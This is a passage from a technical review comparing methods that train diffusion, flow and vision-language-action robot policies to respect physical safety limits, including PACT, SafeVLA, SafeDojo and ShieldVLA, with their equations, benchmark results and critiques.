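The safest alternative to PACT was a simpler method called a *guided rollout*, in which the teacher controls the robot from start to finish and the policy learns to copy the recording. On average, it raised the safe rate by 27 percentage points, compared with 35 for PACT. On stacking, its safe rate was higher than PACT's (59% against 48%), although it completed fewer stacks (66% against 80%). Wu and colleagues do not explain this exception.

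The offline methods also had less data, with 1,000 rollouts each. With its default settings, PACT collects 288 rollouts in each of 20 iterations, or 5,760 in all. Wu and colleagues matched the number of training updates, but some of PACT's advantage over the offline methods could come from using almost six times as many rollouts. Imitating guided rollouts is probably the better first thing to try for anyone who can collect only a modest number of rollouts with privileged state.

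The same caution applies to offline distillation, which uses the same kind of training target as PACT but on a fixed set of rollouts. When trained on rollouts from the base policy, it reached a safe rate of 43%, compared with 71% for PACT. Collecting new rollouts as the policy changes seems to matter a great deal, but the experiment does not separate this effect from the effect of having more data.

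JM2D corrects actions while the robot runs. PACT beat it on all four tasks, most clearly in pouring, where PACT's safe rate was 64% and JM2D's was 40%. The comparison leaves out *SafeBimanual*, the run-time method from which PACT takes two of its three cost functions, so it is unclear how much safety, if any, the student loses compared with a robot that uses the teacher directly.

### When safety training destroys the skill

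Wu and colleagues left three other methods out of the main comparison because they performed so badly. Their success rates were moderate in the first iterations and then collapsed, some to nearly zero, even with extra measures to stabilise training.

Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) imitates the policy's own actions but weights each by exp(A/0.05), capped at 20. Here the *advantage* A is how far the action's safety cost is below the batch average. An action whose cost is 0.15 below average already reaches the cap, so training can copy a small and unrepresentative part of the data. Rejection fine-tuning (RFT) keeps only the good rollouts. With both methods, the range of behaviour shrinks with every iteration, and noise in the cost estimates strongly affects which behaviours remain.

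The surviving behaviour can be safe but useless. An arm that points at a bottle without reaching for it has a poking cost of zero. Once the policy starts doing this, its next batch of rollouts contains more of the same, and the safety cost does nothing to correct it.

Q-score matching (QSM) failed for a different reason. It trains the noise prediction to follow only the cost gradient. Wu and colleagues show that direct distillation reduces to this when the multipliers become very large, because the base policy term vanishes. Their own method collapsed in the same way when they applied the full multipliers from the start instead of increasing them gradually. Even with the gradual schedule, it failed on most tasks at five or ten times the chosen multipliers, and at one-tenth of them, improvement was slow and limited.

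Offline distillation, which trains on a fixed set of rollouts that cannot drift, did not collapse. This supports the idea that the damage comes from the feedback loop between the policy and the data it generates.

PACT is less robust to its other settings than the paper suggests. The paper calls performance relatively stable across different numbers of rollouts and training passes over each batch, but the apple handover is an exception. The table gives results on that task after five iterations.

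| Rollouts per iteration | Passes over each batch | Success | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | – | 63% | 64% |
| 144 | 100 | 47% | 51% |
| 288 | 50 | 60% | 64% |
| 288 | 100 (default) | 75% | 81% |
| 288 | 200 | 45% | 55% |

Halving the rollouts or doubling the passes left the policy worse than it started on both measures. On the other three tasks, extra passes helped slightly. An engineer would have to watch the success rate to notice such a decline, and to find multipliers that are strong enough without ruining the policy. Tuning therefore needs labels for task success, even though the training loss doesn't. A simulator provides these labels automatically, but on a real robot someone has to score the attempts.

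### Why a policy's own data protect its skills

Despite these collapses, there is good evidence that training a model on its own outputs usually preserves more of its old skills than training it on outside examples. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which imitates outside examples. They trained a language model on three kinds of task, and OpenVLA, a VLA that uses neither diffusion nor flow, on picking up a can in simulation. They then tested old skills, which for OpenVLA meant opening and closing drawers. At the same performance on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning had lost much less of their old ability.

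The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the base and fine-tuned models, measured on the new task. In a small image-classification experiment, it explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with at most 58% for any measure of how much the weights had changed. With language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

Training on a model's own outputs keeps this divergence small because it can only reinforce what the model already does. If a base policy behaves safely with probability p, and training removes its unsafe behaviour but keeps the relative odds of everything else, the new policy's divergence from the base is −log p, or about 1.0 for p = 36%. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that no policy that is always acceptable can be closer to the base. Training on demonstrations from a person or a planner isn't limited to what the model already does, so it can move the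 policy arbitrarily far from the base.

Training on data the model generates itself helps keep it close to the base model, but is not strictly necessary. When Shenfeld and colleagues constructed the set of correct labels closest to the base model, supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. This fits PACT's objective, which explicitly penalises divergence.

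One of their results seems to contradict the PACT experiments. On science questions, a language model trained only on its own correct answers forgot about as little as one trained with full reinforcement learning. This training method is essentially RFT, which collapsed on the robot tasks. The most likely explanation is that a language model gets the same questions whatever it answered before, whereas a robot's actions determine what it sees next. A small loss of skill therefore changes the robot's future training data, and a low divergence on familiar states does not protect the policy in unfamiliar ones.

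The two studies also measure different kinds of loss. Shenfeld and colleagues tested skills outside the new task, while Wu and colleagues tested only the task they were making safer. It is unknown whether π0.5 becomes worse at other tasks after PACT teaches it to pour safely.

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) is the closest parallel to PACT's design. The teacher is a model with a demonstration in its input, and the student is the same model without the demonstration, which learns from the teacher on its own outputs. The student also forgot substantially less than it did with supervised fine-tuning, so distillation from a better-informed copy appears to keep the benefit of training on the model's own outputs without needing a reward.

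### Four tasks on real arms

Wu and colleagues ran the real experiments on a robot with two six-jointed arms. Their base policy was a smaller relative of RDT-1B with about 500 million parameters, which they trained from scratch on 200 remote-controlled demonstrations per task. The robot had to pour from a bottle, press a nail into soft putty with a gripper finger, move an egg from a plate to a tray, and place a heat sink on a graphics card (GPU). The bottle stayed capped to avoid spills and refilling, so aligning it above the cup counted as pouring.

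Each task had 25 trials with varied starting positions. Wu and colleagues report task progress, the share of available points earned for steps such as grasping, lifting and releasing, rather than a plain success rate. People judged progress and noted any poking, falling or toppling.

Across the four tasks, the safe rate rose by an average of 36.0 percentage points and task progress by 36.8. With 100 trials per policy, the difference in safe rates has a standard error of at most about 7 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the overall improvement. For a single task, the standard error is up to 14 points. The largest gain was on the GPU assembly, which requires millimetre precision. An overview figure appears to show gains on that task of 47 points in progress and 36 points in safe rate. The safe-rate gain would be nine more safe trials out of 25.

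Some of the progress gain comes from how the tasks are scored, because the alignment cost directly trains behavior that earns points. One of the four points for pouring is for lining up the bottle with the cup, one of the two for the nail task is for lining up the finger with the nail's head, and one of the four for the heat sink is for placing it in the aligned position. The egg task is a cleaner test because it used only the poking cost and gave no points for alignment, and both measures improved there too.

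### What PACT costs

On the real robot, training took eight iterations of 40 rollouts, or 320 per task. If each rollout and reset takes a minute, that is more than five hours of robot time per task, usually with a person present. PACT also learns from rollouts in which the robot pokes and drops things, so the early iterations risk damaging the egg or the heat sink. Training in a simulator avoids both the robot time and the risk of damage, for tasks that the simulator can model well.

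PACT's computing needs are modest by current standards. In simulation, Wu and colleagues post-trained the policies on GeForce RTX 5090 cards, updating all weights of the two smaller policies and using low-rank adaptation for RDT-1B and π0.5. They used a DGX B200 server for the real-robot policy and do not report training hours. Post-training does not change inference time, which is about 92 milliseconds per action chunk for π0.5 and 456 for Diffusion Policy.

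Specifying the cost functions may be the harder part. Each must be differentiable, and someone has to decide which grasp points, axes and heights count as correct. Training on real robots also requires the extra camera and vision models, and if an object is badly hidden from view, the vision models' errors are passed directly into the training targets.

### Violations that remain

After PACT, every policy still broke a limit in more than a third of its rollouts: 35% for Diffusion Policy, 38% for both RDT-1B and π0.5, and 59% for DP3. With the varied bottles, even the two large policies were unsafe in more than half of their rollouts. These figures also omit collisions between the two arms, one of the five common hazards that Deng and colleagues identified.

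None of the costs or tests include contact force. Wu and colleagues describe the poking constraint in the egg task as limiting excessive force, but they report no force measurements. If a gripper closes on the right part of the egg but squeezes too hard, the poking cost is zero, and the trial counts as safe unless the egg falls.

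## Reinforcement learning with a cost budget: SafeVLA and SafeDojo

PACT fixes its multipliers in advance, looks only one action chunk ahead and needs costs with a usable gradient. Constrained reinforcement learning adjusts the multiplier during training to keep the average safety cost of whole rollouts within a budget, and it doesn't need cost gradients. However, it needs a task reward and usually far more training rollouts.

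### A multiplier that adjusts itself

Let J_r be the average reward that a policy π collects in a rollout, J_c its average safety cost and d the budget. Training looks for the solution of

min over π, max over λ ≥ 0 of −J_r + λ(J_c − d).

If a policy is over budget, a larger λ makes this expression as bad as one likes, so only policies within budget can solve it. In practice, training alternates between two updates. One improves the policy for a fixed λ. The other changes the multiplier:

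λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_c − d)),

where α is a step size. The multiplier falls again once the policy is under budget, but if no policy can meet the budget, it keeps growing until the task reward hardly counts.

The policy update follows the gradient

A(s, a) ∇ log π(a|s),

where the advantage A measures how much better things went after action a than they usually do from state s. With a safety cost, A becomes A_r − λA_c, the advantage in reward minus λ times the advantage in cost. The cost itself needs no gradient, so a yes-or-no cost works. A collision also counts against an action taken several seconds earlier. Most of this work uses PPO, which limits how far one update can move the probability of an action, for example to between 0.9 and 1.1 times its old value.

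### SafeVLA: fewer violations in simulated houses

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe *SafeVLA* as the first systematic attempt to build explicit safety constraints into a VLA. Their base policy, SPOC, was trained by imitation in simulation and controls a mobile robot with an arm. It picks from a list of discrete actions, such as moving ahead or rotating right, and does not use diffusion or flow. The robot has to find an object in a house, pick up an object in front of it, or find an object and then pick it up.

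A step has a cost of 1 if the robot collides in a tight corner, hits something it saw earlier but no longer sees, disturbs fragile items near its target, knocks down a precariously placed object, or touches dangerous equipment such as a hot stove. Zhang and colleagues set the budget at 20% of the cost reached by FLaRe, a method that fine-tunes the same kind of policy for task reward alone. For object finding, this budget is about 2.3 violations per rollout. The multiplier starts at 0.001 with a step size of 0.035. Training took 15 to 25 million simulation steps on eight H100 GPUs.

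| Training | Find: success / cost | Pick up: success / cost | Find and pick up: success / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 43.0% / 13.5 | 86.0% / 10.3 | 14.0% / 14.0 |
| Task reward only | 82.2% / 12.4 | 91.2% / 7.1 | 60.5% / 43.4 |
| Task reward minus penalty | 75.0% / 4.8 | 91.8% / 7.5 | 45.0% / 18.2 |
| Budget and adjusted multiplier | 86.5% / 1.9 | 92.8% / 0.4 | 63.7% / 8.1 |

On the longest task, training for reward alone made the robot four times as likely to succeed but tripled its violations. Compared with training for reward alone, the budget reduced total cost across the three tasks by 84%, while average success rose by about three percentage points. Of the several fixed penalties Zhang and colleagues also tried, none that met the same cost limit reached as high a success rate.

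The policy was also safer when it failed. On tasks designed to be impossible, it averaged 2.2 violations, compared with 14.6 for the base policy and 71.7 for a policy trained only for reward. It tended to explore cautiously for a while and then stop.

The training scenes mattered as much as the algorithm, because a policy can only learn from the cost to avoid dangers that it meets in training. When Zhang and colleagues trained the policy in single rooms without the deliberate hazards, its cost for finding objects rose from 1.9 to 5.0 and its success rate fell from 86.5% to 64.5%.

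For manipulation, this evidence is fairly thin. When the base policy searched for objects, 94% of its violations were collisions in corners or with objects out of view. Falling objects and damage to fragile items dropped from 0.56 to 0.08 per rollout, a large relative reduction in an already small number. None of the costs measures force. Zhang and colleagues also ran a policy on a real two-armed robot, but they provide videos rather than success or violation rates.

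The budget limits only average cost, and only in familiar conditions. The policy met it with eight violations per rollout on the longest task, and changing the colours in the scene raised that figure to 15.3. *ShieldVLA* (2026) makes the related criticism that budgets on average cost often leave some violations in place or make the robot too cautious.

### Practice inside a video model

SafeVLA trains a policy on its own unsafe rollouts, which is acceptable only in a simulator. *SafeDojo* (2026) reports that one policy trained this way on a suite of tabletop tasks went through 4,282 unsafe rollouts. SafeDojo instead trains the policy in a *world model*, a network that predicts what the camera would show if the robot carried out a given action chunk.

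The world model is a video generator with 14 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned it on 1,500 simulated rollouts per suite, 750 with a collision and 750 without. During policy training, the VLA takes an image and outputs eight commands, and the world model generates the eight frames that should follow. The last frame becomes the VLA's next input, and the cycle repeats until the imagined rollout ends.

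Two smaller networks score the result. One estimates from each imagined frame whether the task is complete. The other takes the proposed commands and the world model's internal representation of the current scene, and estimates the probability of touching an obstacle at each of the eight steps. On held-out imagined data, this second network assigned a higher contact probability to a step with contact than to a step without it 91–97% of the time, depending on the suite.

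The reward of a rollout is the average success score over all steps, and the cost is the average of the 16 highest contact probabilities. Averaging contact probabilities over all steps would hide short collisions, since 16 steps of certain contact in a rollout of 240 would give a cost of only 0.07. With the top 16, the cost is 1. A brief touch can still stay within the budget of 0.2, because three steps of certain contact give a cost of 3/16, or 0.19.

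### Comparing 16 attempts at a time

SafeDojo uses *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which needs no separate network to predict how well a rollout should go. The policy makes 16 attempts from the same starting image, and training compares them with one another. For attempt i with reward r_i and cost c_i,

A_r = (r_i − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r),

A_c = (c_i − mean of c) / (standard deviation of c),

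and the combined advantage is A_r − λA_c.

Suppose one attempt takes a shortcut that touches an obstacle, and its reward and cost are both one standard deviation above the mean. Another goes around the obstacle, with a reward half a standard deviation above the mean and a cost one standard deviation below it. At λ = 0.2, the shortcut scores 0.8 and the detour 0.7, so training slightly favours the shortcut. Above λ = 0.25, it favours the detour.

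Normalising reward and cost separately means that λ has the same meaning whatever their scales. If the two were combined before normalising, whichever varied more would dominate. But normalising also discards the size of the cost. If sixteen attempts all collide equally badly, their cost advantages are all zero, so the cost does nothing to improve the policy.

SafeDojo updates the multiplier with a budget of 0.2 and a step size of 0.05. At an average cost of 0.5, the multiplier grows by 0.05 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.015 per update and would need about 67 updates to rise from 0 to 1. SafeDojo runs only 20 to 100 updates and starts the multiplier at 0.2, so the starting value matters a lot. On one task, starting at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 gave safe success rates of 38%, 58%, 48% and 26%. Keeping the multiplier fixed at 0.3 gave 46%, compared with 48% when it could adjust, a difference of about one attempt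 in 50. These results are therefore weak evidence on whether the adjustment itself helps, and SafeVLA, which trains for millions of steps, provides better evidence.

### Results with obstacles

*SafeDojo* evaluates its method on SafeLIBERO, a benchmark from *VLSA* (2025) that adds obstacles to 16 LIBERO tasks. The obstacle stands near the target object at Level I and farther away, in the path of the motion, at Level II. Every method started from the same OpenVLA-OFT policy, which had been fine-tuned on collision-free demonstrations, and trained only on Level I. Like SafeDojo, WMPO trains the policy in a video world model, but only for task reward. AEGIS is a run-time filter. The safe rates below are averages of the per-task results.

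| Method | Level I: success / safe / safe success | Level II: success / safe / safe success |
|---|---|---|
| Safe demonstrations only | 52.1 / 63.9 / 39.0% | 52.1 / 70.6 / 43.4% |
| AEGIS | 32.4 / 81.5 / 28.5% | 33.1 / 88.5 / 30.5% |
| WMPO | 60.6 / 64.4 / 44.9% | 55.8 / 68.3 / 46.1% |
| SafeVLA | 54.3 / 71.3 / 45.0% | 56.5 / 75.9 / 49.5% |
| SafeDojo | 64.5 / 72.8 / 53.3% | 57.0 / 73.8 / 49.6% |

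On Level I, SafeDojo's safe success rate was 8.25 percentage points higher than that of SafeVLA, the strongest alternative. The percentages imply about 800 rollouts per method, so random variation among test rollouts alone is unlikely to explain the gap. On Level II, the two methods' results differed by one rollout.

In the table, WMPO raised success but left the safe rate almost unchanged, while SafeVLA and SafeDojo, which both penalise cost, raised the safe rate by similar amounts. The cost term therefore seems to produce most of the safety gain, and training in the world model most of the extra success. SafeDojo's lead may also come partly from training a separate policy for each task, whereas the SafeVLA policies appear to cover a whole suite.

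More than a quarter of SafeDojo's rollouts still ended in a collision, although its average predicted cost at the end of training was 0.10, half the budget, in the one case reported. The researchers acknowledge that meeting the budget in imagined rollouts does not show that the robot meets it in deployment.

The gap between methods was wider on real Franka arms. The five tasks included putting bread in a toaster and stacking blocks with two arms, each with a box in the way, and each method had 10 attempts per task. SafeDojo completed the task in 76% of attempts and did so safely in 70%. For SafeVLA, the figures were 40% and 36%. WoVR, another method that trains in a world model but only on task reward, completed 66% of attempts but only 22% safely, so the robot touched the box in two-thirds of its successful attempts. SafeDojo used 50 collision-free demonstrations per real task and no unsafe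 data from real robots.

Training takes much more compute than the other methods so far. Fine-tuning the world model took eight A800 GPUs, and training the 7-billion-parameter policy took 32 across four machines. The contact labels are also binary, so they don't record how hard the robot presses or how narrowly it avoids contact.

### What a diffusion policy changes

SafeDojo's version of OpenVLA-OFT outputs discrete tokens, each representing one value of one number in a command. The network computes a probability for every possible token, so the log probability of an action chunk is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities. Policy-gradient training needs this log probability, which a diffusion or flow policy does not provide. Preference training had the same problem and used the prediction error as a substitute, but reinforcement learning has a more exact workaround.

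Ren, Lidard and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization* (DPPO), treat every denoising step as an action in its own right. Write a_k for the action chunk with k denoising steps left. The sampler draws the next version from a Gaussian whose mean m_θ comes from the network, so

log π(a_{k−1} | a_k, s) = −‖a_{k−1} − m_θ(a_k, s)‖² / (2σ_k²) + a constant,

which is easy to compute. A rollout becomes a longer chain of decisions, in which the robot moves and collects reward only after the last denoising step of each chunk. With 20 denoising steps and 50 chunks, the chain has 1,000 decisions. To shorten it, Ren and colleagues often freeze the early steps and train only the last ones, for example 10 out of 20.

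The noise σ_k has to be large enough that a small update doesn't change probabilities too much. Suppose a sampled value lies one standard deviation above the old mean, and an update moves the mean 0.01 towards it. The value becomes 1.10 times as likely if σ_k = 0.1, but 1.65 times as likely if σ_k = 0.01, which is far outside the range that PPO normally allows. Ren and colleagues therefore never let σ_k fall below 0.1 when they compute probabilities.

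After training in simulation, a DPPO policy for attaching a table leg succeeded in 16 of 20 attempts on a real arm. A Gaussian policy trained the same way succeeded in 88% of attempts in simulation, but on the real arm it moved jerkily and failed every time. Ren and colleagues suggest that noise added during denoising keeps exploration close to the demonstrated motions, because later denoising steps move the action back towards those motions. This should matter for safety too, though they did not measure that effect.

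A flow policy needs one more change, because its sampler is deterministic after the initial draw. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *π_RL*, add noise to the sampling steps. In their Flow-SDE version, a step of length δ from noise level t has the mean

a_t − δ[v_θ + (g²/(2t)) ε̂], with variance g²δ,

where g sets the amount of new noise and ε̂ = a_t + (1 − t)v_θ is the noise that the network currently predicts. (Chen and colleagues mix two directions of time in their printed formula; this version is consistent with the earlier sections.) The extra term removes slightly more of the old noise to make room for the new. With small enough steps, the policy generates the same distribution of actions as before, and every step now has a Gaussian probability. Their alternative, Flow-Noise, learns how much noise to add and discards the noise network after training.

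Across four simulated benchmarks, Flow-SDE raised the average success rate of π0.5 from 55.6% to 86.6%, and Flow-Noise raised it to 84.7%. *Outcome-Balanced PPO and Policy-Induced Flow Rectification for Flow-Based VLA Policies* (2026) builds on the same Gaussian steps.

Neither DPPO nor π_RL includes a safety cost. Adding one is mathematically simple, since A_r − λA_c can replace the advantage at every denoising step. It is harder to decide whether the budget should apply to the policy with exploration noise or without it. In a test with π0 before training, noise at levels of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 lowered the success rate from 65.2% to 62.3%, 56.0% and 46.6%. But lower noise also slowed learning. After 100 training steps, the policy trained at 0.2 reached 73.1% and the one trained at 0.8 reached 98.1%. A robot exploring with that much noise would probably also collide more often, so the multiplier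 λ would respond to collisions that the noise-free policy might never have. One remedy is to evaluate the policy with its noise on, as *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning* (2026) does for a flow-based VLA that continues to learn in use. A policy that will run without noise would need a separate cost measurement with the noise off.

### When the multiplier destabilises the policy

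Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?*, did combine a diffusion policy with an adjusted multiplier, and found that the obvious combination is unstable. They train the policy to sample actions with probability proportional to exp(−L/β), where β controls how random the policy is and

L = −Q + λ(Q_c − d).

Here Q and Q_c are networks that predict the total future reward and cost after an action. The form resembles PACT's tilted distribution, but it accounts for outcomes beyond the current chunk and has no base policy to stay close to.

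The denoising steps follow the gradient of L, which causes two problems. Early in training, the gradients of Q and Q_c are noisy and point in irregular directions. Each change in λ also reshapes the whole distribution that the policy is learning. In the experiments, λ oscillated, and the policy kept returning to actions with high reward and high risk.

Their method, ALGD, replaces L with an *augmented Lagrangian*:

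L_A = −Q + ([max(0, λ + ρ(Q_c − d))]² − λ²) / (2ρ),

where ρ is a positive constant. Its gradient shows what changes. In L, every action's cost gradient has the weight λ. In L_A, the weight is max(0, λ + ρ(Q_c − d)), which depends on the action. With λ = 0 and ρ = 1, an action that exceeds the budget by 2 gets a weight of 2 at once, whereas the plain version ignores the violation until λ has grown. With λ = 1, an action 2 below the budget gets no weight, so the policy is not pushed to be safer than it has to be. The squared term also makes L_A curve upwards near the limit, which steadies the denoising.

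Cheng and colleagues state that, at the best λ, the augmented form leaves the optimal policy unchanged. That cannot hold in general for a policy that samples many actions. With λ = ρ = β = 1, consider two actions of equal reward, one exactly on budget and one over budget by 1. The first action is 2.7 times as likely as the second under the plain form and 4.5 times as likely under the augmented form. This change makes the policy more cautious, so it does little harm to safety.

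ALGD met the cost limit on every task tested, and its rewards were competitive with those of other safe methods. However, the tasks were simulated navigation and locomotion, and the policies were trained from scratch, so the experiments did not test whether a pretrained policy would keep its skills. How much of the instability would carry over to fine-tuning a robot arm depends on the fine-tuning method. DPPO and π_RL do not follow the gradient of a learned Q, so the irregular gradients would not affect them directly, but swings in the Lagrange multiplier would still change their training objective.

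Cheng and colleagues describe safe online learning with diffusion policies as largely underexplored. *Lagrangian Perturbation Diffusion Steering* (2026) comes closer to post-training because it freezes a pretrained generative policy and applies constrained reinforcement learning only to the policy's latent inputs. The paper presents this as a more efficient way to adapt large policies while preserving their behaviour, rather than as a way to enforce physical limits.

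## Reinforcement learning that predicts violations: ShieldVLA and RADPO

A cost budget responds to violations only after they happen, which is too late when the harm is irreversible. An arm moving towards a glass shelf at 1 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s² needs 1²/(2 × 5) = 0.1 m to stop. If it is 0.06 m from the shelf and still at full speed, its safety cost is zero because it has touched nothing, but no command can prevent the collision.

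A network that predicts future cost can learn that a state is dangerous. However, it predicts an average, and Li, Kim and Herbert (2026) note in *Safe Score Matching* that the average can be within budget even when individual rollouts contain violations.

### Whether a safe continuation exists

*Reachability* replaces the average with a different test, namely whether any continuation from the current state stays safe. Give each state s a margin ℓ(s), which is positive within the limit and negative beyond it. For collisions, the margin could be the distance to the nearest obstacle minus the required clearance. The safety value is

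V(s) = max over policies of the minimum of ℓ(s_t) over all future steps t.

The value V is the worst margin the robot will reach if it acts as safely as it can. If V is negative, every continuation leads to a violation. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) defines the unsafe set as the states where this is true. With no extra clearance required, the arm in the example has a margin of +6 cm but a value of −4 cm, because it needs 10 cm to stop.

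The value obeys a simple recursion: it is the smaller of the present margin and the value of the best reachable next state. But this equation has too many solutions. If the robot can stand still with a margin of 5 cm, then V = min(5, V) holds for every V up to 5. According to *λ-Reachability* (2026), Fisac and colleagues solved this problem in 2019 by adding a discount γ slightly below 1. *ShieldVLA* uses their rule, called a *backup*, to train a network Q that estimates the safety value of taking action a in state s:

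Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) ℓ(s) + γ min(ℓ(s), Q(s′, a′)),

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action. If the margin is +5 cm now, the next value is −2 cm and γ = 0.99, the result is 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × (−2) = −1.93. The value is almost as bad as the coming violation, although nothing is wrong yet. Ordinary reinforcement learning would add the two numbers instead, giving 5 + 0.99 × (−2) = 3.02, and the danger would disappear.

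Discounting delays the warning of a violation. If the margin stays at 5 cm until an unavoidable violation of 2 cm, the value n steps beforehand is 5 − 7 × 0.99ⁿ, which is positive, meaning safe, from 34 steps back. At 50 commands per second, the value therefore warns of this violation only about two-thirds of a second ahead. A γ closer to 1 gives earlier warning but slows learning. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) argues more generally that some discounted versions change the original meaning of reachability.

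### A gate between reward and recovery

ShieldVLA fine-tunes a VLA with PPO while Q, the *safety critic*, learns from stored rollouts. Storing them keeps rare unsafe events available for training. For each camera observation o, the algorithm takes the policy's mean action ā and compares Q(o, ā) with a small threshold δ. Above the threshold, the policy trains on task reward alone, with no safety penalty. Below it, the algorithm ignores the reward and minimises

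−β Q(o, ā),

which moves the mean action in the direction that the critic rates as safer. ShieldVLA still adjusts β to a cost budget, like a multiplier, but β acts only where the critic has flagged danger.

An ablation tested the gate separately by keeping the same critic but using it as a penalty alongside the reward. On a navigation task with a small wheeled robot, the policy trained with the penalty reached its goal without a violation in 33% of rollouts, at an average cost of 7.8. The gate raised that rate to 54% but lowered the average cost only to 6.9.

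For continuous actions, the trained critic's backup uses the next action the current policy would take, whereas the ideal value is based on the safest available action. The critic therefore estimates whether the current policy will stay safe, and it can flag states from which a better policy would avoid a violation. These false alarms are fairly harmless because they only start recovery training earlier.

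Overestimating safety is worse, because the gate may then accept an unsafe action. Li and colleagues prove that if the critic's error never exceeds ε, setting the threshold ε inside the safe region prevents this. But they assume that such a bound exists and do not show how to find it for a trained network. According to the survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), guarantees are difficult because a good estimate takes many samples and networks can forget what they learned earlier.

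ShieldVLA sets δ by hand. On a simulated car, raising it from 0 to 0.1 cut the average cost from 4.24 to 0.57, while success barely changed (42% and 43%). This result supports leaving a buffer, but it does not bound the critic's error. The critic is used only during training, so nothing blocks an unsafe action at run time.

### From camera images to margins

The backup needs a margin at every step, but ShieldVLA is designed for settings that provide only camera images and one label per rollout for whether anything unsafe happened. A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, therefore rates every frame from 0 to 1 on several hazards. For the wheeled robot, these are closeness to an obstacle (weight 5), moving towards it (4), contact (5), hidden obstacles (2) and lack of room to manoeuvre (3). The weighted sum ρ ranges from 0 to 19.

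These scores have no natural zero, so the researchers calibrate them with logistic regression:

P(unsafe | ρ) = 1/(1 + e^(−(aρ + b))), with ℓ = −(aρ + b).

Suppose the fit gives a = 0.5 and b = −4. A frame with a score of 4 then has a 12% probability of being unsafe and a margin of +2. At a score of 12, the probability is 88% and the margin is −2. The margin is therefore the log odds that the frame is safe. It crosses zero at a 50% probability of being unsafe, which need not be the point where the robot touches something.

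The fit also uses crude labels, because every frame of an unsafe rollout counts as unsafe, including early ones, when the robot may have been far from any obstacle. To improve the scores, the researchers collected pairs of frames in which the safe one had received the worse rating. They then used a model with 72 billion parameters to generate new criteria that would distinguish the two frames in each pair. For the wheeled robot, the new criteria were the distance to the obstacle's edge and the overlap between the obstacle and the robot's footprint.

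### Results on five benchmarks

ShieldVLA and SafeVLA, which uses a cost budget, started from the same pretrained policies and trained for the same number of simulated steps. Each result comes from 200 rollouts.

| Benchmark | Task | SafeVLA: safe success / cost | ShieldVLA: safe success / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubins-VL | Steer a simple car past obstacles | 22% / 2.66 | 32% / 1.30 |
| TurtleBot-Nav | Drive a wheeled robot to a coloured ball | 34% / 14.6 | 54% / 6.90 |
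| Safety-CHORES Nav | Reach a target in a house | 59% / 1.82 | 68% / 1.44 |
| Safety-CHORES Fetch | Reach, grasp and place an object | 34% / 8.98 | 49% / 5.50 |
| Franka-Reach | Move an arm past a cylinder to a target | 34% / 13.4 | 45% / 3.50 |

ShieldVLA reports an average of 57% less cost and 13 percentage points more success than SafeVLA. The success figure matches the paper's table, but the table's cost reductions average only about 47%. Counting the cost on Dubins-VL as zero would give 57%, and one passage in the paper says ShieldVLA reached zero cost there, although the paper's results list 1.3.

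Franka-Reach is the closest of the five to ordinary tabletop manipulation and has the largest reduction in cost, 74%. A simulated seven-jointed arm must reach a target without touching an upright cylinder 16 cm wide. The base policy is OpenVLA-OFT, which uses neither diffusion nor flow. Fine-tuning it for task reward alone gave 10% safe success and a cost of 45. ShieldVLA's safe success rate varied by about 3 points across three training seeds, so its lead over SafeVLA is unlikely to be due to chance.

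However, more than half of the attempts still failed or broke the limit, and the task involves no grasping, carried object or intended contact. The average cost of 3.5 is also hard to interpret. The first contact ends a rollout, so the figure cannot be a count of collisions and presumably includes time spent too close to the cylinder.

Training for Franka-Reach ran for 15 million simulation steps and took about 24 hours on eight B200 processors. Rating the images took less than half an hour. All five benchmarks are simulations, and the researchers expect a real robot would need a new calibration and threshold.

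### Do image scores foresee collisions?

ShieldVLA tested the ratings on frames from just before contact, using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe frame gets a worse rating than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing would score 0.5. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.512 with the original criteria and 0.608 with the two added ones. The 2-billion-parameter version scored 0.500 and 0.550, respectively.

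Yet policies trained with the two versions of the scorer performed similarly on TurtleBot-Nav. The smaller scorer led to 56% success at a cost of 7.59, and the larger one to 54% at a cost of 6.90. If a scorer at or near chance produces almost as good a policy, the quality of the ratings cannot explain most of the gain over SafeVLA.

In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) tried to anticipate danger more directly. They used CLIP, an older and simpler model that measures how well an image matches a text, to compare frames from driving simulators with descriptions of safe and dangerous situations. They used the scores to add a bonus to the task reward and to adjust the multiplier slightly.

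Using CLIP lowered the share of episodes that exceeded four times the cost budget from 31.6% to 19.4% in the simulator with the densest traffic, but raised it from 14.0% to 32.7% in the easiest setting. The improvement in dense traffic may partly reflect inactivity, because 28.6% of episodes there had no cost and almost no reward, compared with 5.2% without CLIP.

On a separate racing track, Tetteh and Fleming checked whether the danger scores changed during the 1 to 40 steps before contact. All 96 AUROC values were below 0.5, meaning the scores tended to be lower before contact than at other times. The number of steps since the start of the episode predicted contact better. They did not run this check in the traffic simulator, so it does not fully explain the improvement there, but it gives no evidence that the improvement came from predicting danger.

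Newer vision-language models do better than CLIP but are still unreliable. In *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration*, Wang, Xu and Huang (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 on short simulated clips of a robot sharing a room with a person. The models had to classify each clip as showing no danger, an imminent collision with the surroundings or an imminent collision with the person.

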